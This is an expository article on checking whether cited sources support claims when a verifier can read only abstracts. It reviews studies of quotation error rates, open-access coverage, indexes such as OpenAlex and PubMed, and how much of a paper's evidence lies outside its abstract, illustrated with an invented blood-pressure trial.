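# Checking whether sources support claims when only the abstract can be read

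## What it takes to check that a source supports a claim

A citation links a statement to a source that should support it. A reader who doubts the statement can find the source and compare the two, but few do. Researchers have built programs that do this automatically, most of them based on large language models. Such a program, called a verifier, takes a statement from a text (the claim), looks up the cited paper and judges whether the paper supports the claim.

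Many papers are behind paywalls, but the abstract, the short summary at the start of a paper, is usually free. Much automated checking is therefore abstract-only, meaning that the program judges the whole paper from its abstract. This sometimes works well, but sometimes the deciding evidence is in a part of the paper that the program never read, and the verdict may not reflect that.

### Existence, accuracy and support

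Checking a citation can mean checking that the cited work exists, that the reference gives its authors, title, year and identifier correctly, or that the work supports what the citing author attributes to it. A checker can usually do the first two using public catalogues of publications, even when the paper is behind a paywall. A paywall mainly hinders the third check, because only that one requires reading the paper.

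Some tools deliberately check references without checking whether they support a claim. The program in *CiteCheck* (2026), for example, sorts references into exact ones, minor hallucinations (a real publication with, say, an altered year) and major hallucinations (the program finds no sufficiently similar publication). Even this narrower task has borderline cases. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, treats a wrong detail as an ordinary error if the reference still points to the same work, and as a fabrication if it now identifies a different real one.

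A reference can pass both tests and still not support the claim. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) audited 4,863 citations that three language models with search tools produced while answering open biomedical questions. Only about 0.7% led to no record. Among those that led to a real record, a judging model rated 15.9% as not supporting the claim, and a second judge from a different model family rated 10.6% that way. In one case, a model gave a roughly correct figure for a vaccine's efficacy but attached the identifier of an eye-disease study that never mentions a vaccine. Both judges read only titles and abstracts, so these rates also come from abstract-only checking, although a small recheck on full texts gave a similar rate.

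A claim can also be false even though its source supports it exactly as worded. Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz (2026) therefore distinguish fact-checking from the task of *RefVerifier*, a tool that checks a manuscript's citations for its peer reviewers. They ask whether the cited source substantiates the claim, regardless of the rest of the literature.

### How often human authors get it wrong

The problem is much older than language models. Medical researchers have counted such mistakes since the 1980s. They distinguish citation errors, such as a misspelt name or a wrong page number, from quotation errors, where a writer attributes to a real source something that isn't in it. "Quotation" here includes paraphrase.

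In the largest summary, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, Baethge and Jergas (2025) pooled 46 studies with 32,074 quotations and estimated that 16.9% were wrong (95% confidence interval 14.1 to 20.0). Roughly half of the errors were major, affecting 8.0% of all quotations. As an example of a major error, they describe papers that said immediate memory was intact in Korsakoff's syndrome but cited sources that did not mention the syndrome. Their example of a minor error is a quotation that gave "42 patients" when the source had 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

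Error rates vary very widely between studies. The 95% prediction interval, the range in which the rate of a further study would probably fall, runs from 5% to 46%. The quotations date from 1984 to 2022, and the error rate shows no trend over that time (p = 0.85).

The same researchers' earlier estimate was higher, mostly because they calculated it differently. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) estimated an error rate of 25.4% from 28 studies, whose individual results ranged from 6.7% to 83%. That analysis mostly divided the number of errors by the number of references, but papers cite each reference about 1.6 times on average. In 2025 the researchers divided by the number of quotations instead, and when they applied this method to the 28 older studies, they got 17.0%. *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles* (Mogull, 2017) had already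 made much the same correction to 15 studies and estimated 14.5%. Where the data allowed, it also excluded citations of a secondary source in place of the original.

I̶n̶ the newer estimate has a soft spot of its own.

Twenty-two of the 46 studies did not record how many quotations they examined, so Baethge and Jergas filled in the number from the average. The error rate was 12.7% in those studies and 21.5% in the other 24. The researchers take this as a sign that their method is conservative. That seems fair, so the true average is probably above 16.9%.

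Nearly all of this evidence comes from medicine. The best evidence for other fields is *How do authors perceive the way their work is cited?* (Wakeling, Paramita and Pinfield, 2025), a survey in which 2,648 authors each judged a real citation of their own work. Of these, 16.6% did not consider the citation appropriate, which is very close to the medical figure, and the differences between disciplines were not statistically significant. But only about 2% of the invited authors replied, and fewer than 500 of those who did named a discipline outside the health and life sciences.

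Baethge and Jergas advise authors not to quote from abstracts. Some authors in the survey also blamed colleagues who cite a paper after reading only its abstract. A verifier with access only to abstracts has the same limitation.

### Why peer reviewers check few citations

*Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that peer reviewers check citations selectively, although peer review would be the natural place to catch these errors. The 12 reviewers interviewed, half from human–computer interaction and half from AI, check the citations that the argument depends on, such as those that define the research gap or the competing methods, and skip the background. They care more about novelty than about the reference list. Several regarded correct citation as the author's job, and some felt unable to judge citations at all outside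 their own specialty. One estimated that a non-specialist cannot verify 90% of citations. The reviewers had not found any instructions on checking citations.

The same team later surveyed 203 researchers with reviewing experience about the obstacles to checking citations. The most common was lack of time (87.7%), followed by difficulty finding the exact statement in the source (63.1%). Restricted access to the cited paper was an obstacle for 40.4%. Of the 188 who consult reviewer guidelines, half said the guidelines do not explicitly mention checking citations. The respondents had all published at one of two computing conferences, and the response rate was below 5%, so the percentages may not apply to medicine, where a checker can open far fewer papers.

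A program could save a reviewer time and find the right passage, but without a subscription it can't read the full text of a paywalled paper either.

### Verdicts and access levels

A verifier first has to identify the claim that the source is meant to support. The citation sentence, the sentence that carries the reference, often contains more than that claim. It may report one system's accuracy with one reference and another system's speed with a second, and neither source needs to support both. Citing authors also add comparisons and implications of their own. In *Understanding before verifying*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a language model to remove these additions and restate the remainder as a plain sentence about the cited study. Another step then searches the study for evidence.

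The checker then gives a verdict. *DeepSciVerify* (Sadeghi, Khajavi and colleagues, 2026) uses the three common options: the cited work supports the claim, contradicts it, or provides not enough information (NEI) to decide. Some schemes are finer. Mocan and colleagues add "partially supported" for overstatements and missing nuances, and He and colleagues' annotators chose among six categories. Finer grades leave more room for disagreement. Three annotators applied the six categories with an agreement of 0.75, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, but Jergas and Baethge mention an older study in which agreement on minor errors was only 0.26.

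A verdict of "not enough information" (NEI) needs the most care, because it describes only the text that the verifier read, which may be only part of the paper. If the verifier has read everything, including the supplementary files, and found nothing that bears on the claim, the citation fails. The citing author has attributed to the source something that is not in it, which most studies of quotation errors would count as a major error. But if the verifier has read only the abstract, we can conclude almost nothing about the citation from an NEI verdict, since the evidence may be elsewhere in the paper.

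Some labels can only be assigned after reading the whole paper. In the classification by He and colleagues, a citation is "peripheral", which counts as a major error, when the paper is on a related topic but never states the proposition. In *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark of claims that peer reviewers make about manuscripts, "not supported" includes content that is demonstrably absent. An abstract can't establish that something is absent from the full paper. The title is enough to show that an eye-disease study doesn't support a claim about a vaccine, but confirming that a paper on the right topic lacks the claim requires the full text.

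A verdict therefore means little without the access level behind it, that is, how much of the source the verifier could read. There are four:

- the bibliographic record, with title, authors, journal and year;
- the abstract;
- the prose of the full text;
- the full text together with its tables, figures and supplementary files, the extra documents that journals host beside an article.

Prose and tables count separately because a program can have one without the other. For example, the system from He and colleagues searches a list of the paper's sentences.

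### An invented trial with five claims

In an invented example, a trial randomly assigns 400 adults to a new drug or a placebo. According to the abstract, the drug lowered systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) by 8 mmHg at 12 weeks. That result covers only the 290 people who completed treatment, and the reduction for all 400 was 4 mmHg, but these details appear only in the body of the paper.

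Five later papers cite the trial, each for a different claim. The table gives the verdict a careful verifier would reach at each access level. It omits the bibliographic record because a title could show only that the trial is on the right topic.

| Claim | Abstract | Prose of the full text | With tables, figures and supplementary files |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug lowered blood pressure | Supports | Supports | Supports |
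| Doctors adjusted the dose every two weeks | NEI | Supports (methods section) | Supports |
| Pressure fell by 8 mmHg among all randomised patients | Seems to support | Contradicts | Contradicts |
| Dizziness was twice as common on the drug | NEI | NEI | Supports (a table) |
| The drug had no effect in people over 70 | NEI | NEI | Supports (a supplementary file) |

The abstract confirms that the drug lowered pressure, since 8 and 4 are both reductions. It contains nothing that confirms or refutes the claims about dosing, dizziness and older patients, though the rest of the paper might. The right verdict on those three claims is "not enough information" (NEI), even though all three citations are sound. Counting NEI as a failed citation would wrongly fault three authors who cited the paper carefully.

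The claim about all randomised patients is a worse problem because nothing in the abstract looks incomplete. The abstract describes a trial of 400 people and a fall of 8 mmHg. A verifier that combines the two returns false support, a verdict of "supports" for a claim that the full paper does not support. Sadeghi and colleagues' system escalates, or goes on to the full text, only when the abstract yields NEI (not enough information). Under that rule, the verifier checks the dosing claim against the methods section and finds the answer there, but it accepts the 8 mmHg claim from the abstract alone and never reaches the 4 mmHg figure in the full text.

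## How much of the literature a checker can open

The invented trial was easy to check because its text was available at every access level. A real verifier starts with one line in a reference list. It has to identify the document, find a copy that a program can open, and confirm that the copy is the work the author cited.

### From a reference to the right document

The verifier first splits the reference into authors, title, journal, year and sometimes an identifier. This is commonly done with GROBID, an open-source program that turns PDFs of papers into structured text. According to CORE (2023), a service that collects open-access papers, GROBID and a lookup service together match references in PDFs to identifiers with an F1 score above 0.95. F1 penalises both missed and wrong matches, and a perfect score is 1. Even at that score, a paper with 40 references could have a couple of mistakes.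 OpenAlex, a large free index of scholarly works, has run GROBID on about 43 million papers. Its *Fulltext* help page warns that a meaningful share of the results contain errors, such as missing or duplicated references.

If the reference includes an identifier, the verifier looks it up next. The most common is the DOI (digital object identifier), a permanent code that publishers usually register with the nonprofit Crossref. A wrong DOI is more dangerous than a missing one, because the lookup succeeds and returns another paper. This is how the vaccine claim in Jeong's audit came to cite an eye-disease study. The verifier therefore has to compare the returned title and authors with those in the reference.

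Some papers have no DOI on record. *Beyond openness* (2025) could not match Chinese journal articles in OpenAlex to a Chinese database by DOI alone, because so many of the OpenAlex records lacked one. A likely reason is that China's registration agencies offer no open data service like Crossref's.

Without an identifier, the verifier searches by title. Titles are rarely missing. *Evaluating Multilingual Metadata Quality in Crossref* (2025) found that 0.3% of sampled records had no title. Near matches are probably a bigger danger, since a conference paper, a published comment or a correction can have almost the same title as the article. OpenAlex has the same problem when it groups copies of a work. According to its *Works Overview*, it treats a shared identifier as proof that two copies belong together, and otherwise compares simplified titles and author names.

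If the search finds nothing, the reference may be invented, or the index may not include the work. A verifier that treats every failed search as proof of fabrication will wrongly accuse authors who cite work the index omits, such as articles in Chinese journals.

Once it has identified the work, the verifier fetches the abstract and looks for a free full text. The usual places are the publisher's page, PubMed Central (the free archive of the US National Library of Medicine), preprint servers such as arXiv, and university repositories. OpenAlex searches these places in advance and links to the copy it ranks highest. Under the rules in OpenAlex's *Open access*, publishers' copies rank above repositories' copies. Within each group, the published version ranks first, then the accepted manuscript (the text after peer review), then the version first submitted.

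A free copy of a paper may have the right title and authors but different contents from the cited version. Unpaywall, a service for finding free copies that now belongs to OpenAlex, notes that a repository copy may be either a preprint or the published version. Suppose the invented trial first appeared as a preprint with only the 8 mmHg result, and the authors added the 4 mmHg figure at a peer reviewer's request. A verifier that read the whole preprint would still return false support for the claim about all randomised patients. OpenAlex lists the version of each copy, so a verifier can at least report which one it read.

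The last step, turning the file into text, can also fail. GROBID can't read scanned pages, and it sometimes cuts sections short. Westergaard, Stærfeldt and colleagues (2018), in *A comprehensive and quantitative comparison of text-mining in 15 million full-text articles*, converted millions of PDFs from Elsevier and Springer. They discarded 51,399 files that yielded no text and another 263,902 whose very short average word length suggested a broken conversion. They also deleted every line in which digits made up more than a tenth of the text. That was reasonable for their purpose of finding genes and diseases that papers mention together, but a verifier that did the same could delete the effect size it needed to check.

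### Which indexes have the abstract

Abstracts are almost always available for recent open-access papers in biomedicine. In *Invisible to humans, visible to machines*, Czuma (2026) drew a random sample of 4,000 English-language research articles from 2024 in PubMed Central's open-access collection and requested each abstract from four free services. PubMed (the National Library of Medicine's index) and OpenAlex each returned 99.4% of the abstracts, Semantic Scholar 98.3% and Crossref 75.4%.

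Crossref has an abstract only if the publisher deposits one. In Czuma's sample, it had no abstracts for the 360 Elsevier articles or the 105 American Chemical Society articles, although all were free to read. It had abstracts for 75% of Springer Nature's articles and 99% of Wiley's. Wiley had begun depositing abstracts only in August 2023, according to Crossref's *I4OA Hall of Fame 2023 edition*. Borrego and Urbano (2025), in *OpenAlex*, cite an analysis that found Taylor & Francis and the engineering society IEEE also deposited none in 2023 and 2024.

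OpenAlex used to fill most of these gaps because it also takes abstracts from PubMed and publishers' websites. *More open abstracts?* (Kramer, 2024) found that in October 2024 OpenAlex had abstracts for 83% of journal articles from 2022–2024, against 52% in Crossref. OpenAlex had already removed the abstracts of Springer Nature's paywalled articles in November 2022. The 83% figure is now out of date because OpenAlex began removing Elsevier's in November 2024. Kramer expected this to remove up to 11.5 million abstracts. Coverage of Elsevier's articles from 2022–2024 fell from about 80% to 22.5%, according to an article summarised by Library Learning Space (2025). The removals affect paywalled papers, for which a checker most needs the abstract.

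OpenAlex's chief executive, Priem (2025), reported in *Questions/Answers* that every lawyer he had asked considered abstracts to be under copyright, at least in the United States. For legal reasons, OpenAlex distributes each abstract as a list of words with their positions (OpenAlex, *Attributes*). A program can easily put the words back in order, though the result sometimes includes headings or keywords that aren't part of the abstract.

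Abstracts are missing from a much larger share of OpenAlex as a whole. Borrego and Urbano found no abstract for 40% of its 271 million standard records in November 2025. *Tracing the Flow of Knowledge From Science to Technology Using Deep Learning* (2025) found no English abstract for 45.5% of works in the May 2024 version. These figures overstate the problem for a citation checker, because the index also contains tables of contents, advertisements and library guides, which never had abstracts.

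In medicine, PubMed has many of the abstracts that the other indexes lack. It was missing only 26 abstracts in Czuma's entire sample, so it must have had nearly all of Elsevier's 360. Engineering and the humanities have no free index as complete, so a verifier that almost always finds an abstract in medicine may often fail to find one in those fields.

Czuma mainly examined whether PubMed preserves the characters in abstracts, which matters for a verifier that searches for exact quotations. Greek letters and mathematical symbols were nearly always preserved. But PubMed replaces typographic dashes, minus signs and curly quotation marks with plain keyboard characters, so an exact search for a sentence copied from the publisher's page can fail even when the PubMed abstract contains that sentence.

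### How many papers are free to read

About half of new papers are free to read. The *OA Dashboard* from STM, the publishers' trade association, covers 4.2 million articles, reviews and conference papers from 2025. Of these, 44% were "gold", meaning the publisher made the final version free immediately. Another 3% were "green", with a free copy only in a repository, and 3% were "bronze", free on the publisher's site but without a clear open licence. The gold share was 40% in 2024, according to the previous edition.

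Older papers are much less open. *Funders' open access mandates* (Céspedes, Hare and colleagues, 2026) examined 28.8 million articles and reviews published since 2009. Roughly three-quarters of the articles published until 2020 were not openly available as of 2025, although they had had years to become free. Most references in a typical paper are to earlier work, so a checker will usually find fewer free texts than the figure for new papers suggests.

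The gold share now differs little between broad fields. In 2025 it was one percentage point higher in the social sciences and humanities than in science, technology and medicine, according to STM's *Open Access Uptake by Discipline*. Ten years earlier, publishers offered a gold option for 67% of scientific and medical papers but only 39% of those in the social sciences and humanities.

The share of articles that are free to read varies more between publishers and between countries. Some publishers, such as PLOS, make everything they publish free, while the *2024 Open Access Report* puts the share at 50% for Springer Nature's primary research. Hybrid journals, which charge for subscriptions but let authors pay to make single articles free, are far less open. The *Hybrid Open Access Dashboard* tracks 13,019 hybrid journals covered by agreements between publishers and libraries or funders. Only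 19% of their 2024 articles had a Creative Commons licence, a standard licence that allows sharing and reuse, but the share was 56% for articles whose lead author worked in Germany. Ouvrir la Science's *The 2025 French Open Science Monitor* reports that 62% of French publications across all kinds of journals were free to read.

The share of papers a checker can open is rising, but unevenly. According to STM's *Total View*, the share of subscription-only papers grew in 2024, probably because China and India, where open access is less common, published more.

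OpenAlex has a lower overall figure, 37% of about 322 million works, because it includes all years and many kinds of documents. It classifies them as follows:

| Status in OpenAlex | Meaning | Share of works |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond | In a fully open journal that charges authors nothing | 5% |
| Gold | In any other fully open journal | 5% |
| Hybrid | Free under an open licence in a subscription journal | 3% |
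| Bronze | Free on the publisher's page, without an identifiable open licence | 4% |
| Green | Paywalled at the publisher, with a free copy in a repository | 21% |
| Closed | Everything else | 63% |

These labels don't match STM's, which counts hybrid articles as gold. The green shares also differ, at 21% in OpenAlex and 3% in STM's figures for 2025. Timing probably explains part of the gap, since many repository copies appear only after an embargo, a waiting period that the publisher sets.

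### Free to read but not licensed for machines

A program that downloads an article, stores it and passes it to a language model makes copies, and it may need permission to do so even if the article is free for anyone to read. OpenAlex counts a work as open if anyone can read it without paying or logging in, whatever its licence. Roughly two-thirds of its open works, 80 million of 121 million, are green or bronze, and neither status requires an open licence. STM's *Methodology & Notes* points out that bronze articles may also be free only for a limited time. A verdict based on one may therefore be impossible to recheck later.

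An "open" licence may still have conditions. OpenAlex deliberately uses a broad definition of "open" that includes licences forbidding commercial use and modified versions. It also offers PDFs of more than 50 million works for download, but states that these keep their original copyright and that it grants no additional rights to them.

Technical barriers also limit access. OpenAlex leaves out copies on ResearchGate, an academic social network that requires a login, and on SSRN, a preprint server that makes visitors solve a puzzle after a few downloads. PubMed Central prohibits bulk downloading except through designated services. Publishers' sites often block automated visitors, even from articles that people can read for free. A failed download therefore doesn't show that a paper is behind a paywall. Recording blocked downloads separately from paywalls is useful because a person can easily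 open the free papers and finish the checks.

### What copyright law and funders' rules change

Some countries let researchers copy texts for computer analysis without asking the publisher. The European Union's 2019 copyright directive gives this right to research organisations for scientific purposes, and to everyone else unless the rights holder has opted out. The United Kingdom has had an exception for non-commercial research since 2014. The United States has no specific exception, so users there rely on fair use, which courts decide case by case.

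The European and British exceptions apply only to works that the user can already lawfully read. A university can use them to run a verifier over journals it subscribes to, but they don't give access to anyone without a subscription.

Funders' rules can increase the number of papers a checker can open, because they require authors to make a copy public. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest US funder of medical research, has required this since 2008, at first allowing authors up to 12 months after publication. In 2022 the White House recommended that all federal agencies end such delays. Since 1 July 2025, NIH has required authors to submit the accepted manuscript to PubMed Central for release on the day of publication, as Céspedes and colleagues describe.

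The new rule mostly helps citation checkers with papers less than a year old, because NIH-funded papers were already due in PubMed Central within a year. It doesn't open papers from before the mandate, and the White House recommendation doesn't cover private or foreign funders. Many papers have no funder that could impose a rule. Of the 28.8 million papers that Céspedes and colleagues studied, 10.3 million (36%) reported no funding. The version that the rule makes free is the accepted manuscript, which may differ from the published article.

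In *Public Access* (2026), GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, concluded that closer alignment with White House guidance on reuse rights could help others build on the research. So a paper can be free to read under a federal policy and still have unclear terms for machine use.

In Europe, a group of funders launched Plan S, which since 2021 has required immediate open access to the research they pay for. Céspedes and colleagues see 2021 as a turning point, but access also rose among researchers whose funders had not joined and among those with no reported funding, so it is hard to tell how much of the growth the plan caused.

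### Why success rates differ so much

Sadeghi and colleagues' verifier retrieved 94.9% of the abstracts and 80.8% of the full texts it looked for. Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, had full texts for only 114 of 329 medical studies, or 35%. This difference is not evidence that one team had better software.

Polzak and colleagues collected studies cited in reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that summarises evidence on medical treatments. The reviews appeared between 2014 and 2024, so most of the studies they cite probably date from years when most papers were closed. The researchers used only redistributable full texts from an existing dataset, so they would have missed a paper that was free on the publisher's site but not in the dataset. Their abstract coverage was 100% because they excluded any review that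 cited a study without an abstract in PubMed.

The age of a paper's references alone can make a big difference to how many a verifier can open. Suppose a paper has 40 references, 10 to recent work, half of which is free, and 30 to older work, a quarter of which is free. A verifier could expect to open 12 or 13, just under a third. If all 40 were to recent work, it could expect to open 20. This is only a rough illustration, but the first result is close to what Polzak and colleagues found.

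The share of papers that are open also varies by publisher. Céspedes and colleagues found that, among papers supported by three Brazilian funders, 41–47% of those in journals from the seven largest publishers were open, compared with 70–71% of those published elsewhere.

How much a verifier can read also depends on who runs it. Westergaard and colleagues obtained their 15 million full texts from Springer and Elsevier through the library of the Technical University of Denmark. With that access, a verifier could read many of the papers whose abstracts are now missing from OpenAlex. An independent researcher running the same program without a subscription might be able to read only the titles of those papers.

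## What papers report outside their abstracts

Whether an abstract is enough to check a claim depends mostly on what the claim is about, because papers tend to put the same kinds of information in the same sections. According to Westergaard and colleagues, the abstract of a typical biomedical paper gives only the most important findings. The introduction covers what was already known, the methods section explains how the researchers did the work, the results section reports the findings in depth, and the discussion puts them in perspective and mentions limitations.

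A verifier can therefore make a reasonable guess about where the evidence is before opening the paper. The table sorts the five claims about the invented trial by where their evidence probably is. It also includes a sixth claim, from a paper that cites the trial for its authors' warning about the 110 participants who did not finish treatment.

| What the claim is about | Where the evidence usually is | Claim about the invented trial |
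|---|---|---|
| The main finding | Abstract | The drug lowered blood pressure |
| Methods and study conditions | Methods section | Doctors adjusted the dose every two weeks |
| The size of an effect, its uncertainty and the people it covers | Results section, though the abstract often has the main figure | Pressure fell by 8 mmHg among all randomised patients |
| Secondary outcomes, subgroups and null results | Results section, tables or supplementary files | The drug had no effect in people over 70 |
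| Harms | Results section or tables | Dizziness was twice as common on the drug |
| Limitations | Discussion section | The authors warned that 110 participants did not finish treatment |

This is only a rule of thumb, since a paper's main finding depends on its purpose. If researchers ran a trial to test whether a drug is safe, the abstract will report the harms. If they invented a laboratory technique, the abstract will describe it.

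The invented trial's abstract contains nothing to settle the claims about dosing, older patients, dizziness and dropouts, so a careful verifier returns "not enough information" (NEI) for each. Claims about the size of an effect, such as the 8 mmHg figure, are more likely to be wrongly judged as supported.

Many citation sentences also combine several kinds of claim. "This well-tolerated drug lowers blood pressure" covers both the main finding and harms, but the trial's abstract supports only the part about blood pressure. A verifier that gives one verdict for the whole sentence could easily miss that.

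### Methods, numbers and null results

Abstracts usually say something about methods, but often omit the detail that a citing author mentions. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) used a program to search roughly 350,000 papers from many disciplines for signs that the researchers had used AI. The program found sentences about methods in both the abstract and the full text of 93.1% of the papers. However, it identified AI methods in 7.6% of the papers from their full texts and in only 2.1% from their abstracts. So a verifier checking the claim that a team used a neural network would often find that the abstract doesn't mention one.

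Biologists leave many of their experimental tools out of the abstract too. In *Textpresso*, Müller, Kenny and Sternberg (2004) tested how many of 965 articles about the roundworm *C. elegans* a keyword search would find. An expert had recorded which of six types of data each article contained, such as data from experiments with antibodies. Searching the abstracts found 44.6% of the articles, and searching the full texts found 94.7%. For antibodies, gene mapping and transgenes (genes that researchers insert into an animal), the figures were about 10% for abstracts and 70% for full texts.

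The full-text search also returned more irrelevant articles. Only 30.4% of its results contained the right type of data, compared with 52.3% for the abstract search, because a word can appear in the body of a paper for many reasons. Similarly, a verifier that reads the full text instead of the abstract is more likely to find the evidence, but also more likely to find passages that only resemble it.

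Numbers are even more concentrated in the body. In *The structural and content aspects of abstracts versus bodies of full text*, Cohen, Johnson and colleagues (2010) compared the abstracts and bodies of 97 articles on mouse genetics by counting what appeared in parentheses, where authors often put statistics. The abstracts had 11 data values in parentheses and the bodies had 2,116. For P values, which indicate how easily chance could explain a result, the counts were 2 and 146.

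Much of this difference is due to length, since the bodies had about 25 times as many words as the abstracts. Per word, data values were still nearly eight times as common in the bodies, and P values about three times as common. These counts are rough because the program left more than a quarter of the parentheses unclassified. Clinical trial abstracts tend to contain more numbers than genetics abstracts, so the gap is probably smaller for trials.

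Details of what the researchers studied follow the same pattern. Cohen and colleagues found a drug name in 18 of the 97 abstracts but in 85 of the bodies, and a specific mutation in one abstract but 19 bodies. But 94 abstracts and all 97 bodies mentioned a gene, which is unsurprising because these were genetics papers, where a gene is usually the main subject.

The social sciences seem to be similar. *Context Selection for Hypothesis and Statistical Evidence Extraction from Full-Text Scientific Articles* (Koneru, Wu and Rajtmajer, 2026) uses 2,257 papers from the social and behavioural sciences. In each paper, experts had traced a finding from the abstract to a hypothesis in the body, and then to the statistical evidence for it. This evidence, such as regression coefficients and confidence intervals, was typically in the results section. However, the experts always looked for it in the body,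 so the dataset can't show how many abstracts also contain it.

There is less evidence about null results. Cohen and colleagues counted the words "no", "not" and "neither" and found 5.3 per thousand words in the bodies of papers and 3.8 in the abstracts. Authors may be leaving null results out of their abstracts, but "not" has so many other uses that the count is weak evidence of this. None of these studies counted harms or subgroup results.

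### Counting findings instead of words

Blake (2010), in *Beyond Genes, Proteins, and Abstracts*, identified the scientific claims in 29 biomedical articles and found fewer than 7.84% of them in the abstracts. Of all the claims, 77.12% were explicit, so at least three-quarters of those outside the abstracts must have been explicit too, and a verifier with the full text could find them stated directly.

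A much larger automated count gave a similar result. In *Large-Scale Event Extraction from Literature with Multi-Level Gene Normalization*, Van Landeghem, Björne and colleagues (2013) ran a program on 21.9 million abstracts and 460,000 full texts to extract "events", which are statements about molecular processes, such as one protein binding to another. The researchers treated two events as the same if they had the same structure and involved the same genes. Only 7% of the events in the body of an article also appeared in its abstract, and only 37% appeared in any abstract in the collection.

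The program's errors probably make the 7% too low. When the researchers checked 100 events from article bodies by hand, only 62% were correct, and a wrongly extracted event is unlikely to have a match in the abstract. If none of the wrong events had a match, about 11% of the correct ones did. The program read only the prose, so it missed everything in tables and figures.

Abstracts inevitably score low in such a count because they are so short. In the articles that Cohen and colleagues studied, the title and abstract made up about 4% of the words. But Van Landeghem and colleagues found more events per sentence in abstracts, with 43 per 100 sentences compared with 25 in full texts.

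The largest comparison seems to show the opposite. Westergaard and colleagues used 10.4 million articles for which they had both the abstract and the full text. Their program scored pairs of terms that occur together, such as a disease and a gene, and they compared the scores with associations already recorded in databases. They measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a true pair scores higher than a false one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

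Full texts did better on all three kinds of pair, but not by much:

| Kind of pair | Abstracts | Full texts |
|---|---|---|
| Disease and gene | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Protein and protein | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Protein and part of the cell | 0.62 | 0.71 |

Westergaard and colleagues call the improvement "not overwhelming". They suggest that associations in abstracts are more likely to end up in databases, which would favour abstracts in this test. They also point out that the literature is highly redundant.

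Redundancy explains most of the apparent conflict with the 7% figure, I̶ think.

 

The program could find a pair in any of the 10.4 million articles, and a well-known association is likely to appear in at least one abstract. When the researchers used a larger collection of 16.5 million abstracts, the score for diseases and genes rose from 0.81 to 0.85, almost halfway to the full-text score. A citation checker can't make up for missing text this way, because other papers' abstracts don't show what the cited paper supports.

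### What later papers cite

None of these figures measures the share of citations that a reader can check from the abstract alone. The events and claims in the body of a paper include background from the introduction and minor steps that nobody will cite. Keywords are even weaker evidence because they indicate only a paper's topics. Citing authors pick a few things from a paper, probably its main findings most often.

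Suppose a paper contains 100 findings, 7 of them in the abstract, and 50 later papers cite it. If 35 of those papers cite it for one of the 7, the abstract covers 70% of the citations even though it contains only 7% of the findings.

The closest measurement comes from computer science. In *Echoes of Citations*, Tan, Tandon and colleagues (2026) collected 1,224 papers with at least 20 citations each, and the sentences citing them. They kept only sentences that credit the cited paper with an improvement, a new proposal or a new finding. They used one language model to list each paper's main claims, once from the abstract and once from the full text, and a second to score from 0 to 10 how well each claim matched each citation sentence.

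The table shows the share of citation sentences that matched at least one claim. The ranges cover results from two versions of the program that listed the claims.

| Minimum score for a match | Claims from the abstract | Claims from the full text |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 83–85% | 82–84% |
| 7 | 58–62% | 78–79% |
| 8 | 48–52% | 68–70% |

Tan and colleagues chose 7 as their standard, which gives the full text a lead of almost 20 percentage points, but the lead disappears if the standard is 6. Human raters agreed with the model's scores to within one point in 92% of the cases they checked, but a one-point difference is enough to change the conclusion.

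Abstracts seem to contain the gist of most of what people cite, but often to lack the specifics. A verifier needs support for the specifics as well as the gist. For example, "pressure fell by 8 mmHg" and "pressure fell by 8 mmHg among all randomised patients" are very similar, but only the first has any support in the invented trial.

Even the stricter figures may overstate how well abstracts cover what papers are cited for. Tan and colleagues kept only sentences about improvements, proposals and findings, which removed many of the citations that credit a paper for a dataset or a procedure. A match also means only that two sentences are similar, not that the paper supports the claim. On the other hand, citing authors often leave out exact figures, which makes an abstract-only check easier. Of the 100 claims without a good match that the researchers examined, 30 were specific numerical comparisons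 that the citation sentences often didn't repeat.

There is some direct evidence from molecular biology that people cite papers for details outside the abstract. Divoli, Nakov and Hearst (2012), in *Do Peers See More in a Paper Than Its Authors?*, compared papers' abstracts with sentences citing those papers. In 23 sentences that each cited a single paper, they found 73 concepts missing from the cited paper's abstract. Most were experimental methods or biological entities such as proteins. The sentences cited only five papers between them, so the study doesn't show how common such citations are.

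### Why a summary needs less than a check

For some tasks, reading the full text brings little or no benefit. *Affinage* (Di Bernardo and Cheeseman, 2026) describes a system that summarises what each human gene does. One language model reads the abstracts of papers about a gene and lists the findings that rest on direct experiments. A second model writes a summary from that list. The system has covered 19,293 genes.

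To find out what they missed by reading only abstracts, Di Bernardo and Cheeseman repeated the reading step with full texts for a test set of 100 genes, about half of them chosen because they were difficult. They could retrieve the full text of only about 46% of the papers. For the 76 genes that had substantial summaries from both abstracts and full texts, the model listed 1,075 findings from full texts, 16.2% more than the 925 from abstracts. Reading full texts used about 15 times as many tokens, the units of text by which language models are priced. A judge model from another company compared the summaries and rated the full-text version better 20 times, the abstract version better 24 times, and the two equal 33 times. Di Bernardo and Cheeseman concluded that abstracts are the right default for summarising the whole genome.

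That conclusion seems right for their purpose, but the test probably understates what full texts contain because more than half of the papers were unavailable. If those papers had yielded extra findings at the same rate, the increase would have been about 35%.

Other work on summaries and indexing also found little or no benefit from using full texts. *Abstracts or full text?* (2026) had language models write summaries of biomedical papers for the general public. Summaries based on abstracts scored higher overall than those based on full texts, and the models produced them about five times as fast. *Is searching full text more effective than searching abstracts?* (Lin, 2009) mentions a tool that suggests subject headings for medical papers. Its developers extended it to full texts, but the gain was modest and probably not worth the effort.

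A summary can still be good without some of the detail in the full texts, because its writer chooses what to include. In the gene test, the model listed about 12 findings per gene from the abstracts and 14 from the full texts, but summaries by the chosen model contained only about five supported claims each. Most findings had to be merged or left out anyway, so two more made little difference. Genes also usually have several papers about them, so if one abstract omits an important result, another may include it.

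The evaluation was also lenient, because the judge compared two summaries for overall quality and didn't check whether either contained a particular detail. The judge separately rated 97.95% of the claims in the summaries as supported, but it checked them against the same abstracts the system had used. This is good evidence that the system rarely fabricates claims, but it doesn't show what the abstracts left out.

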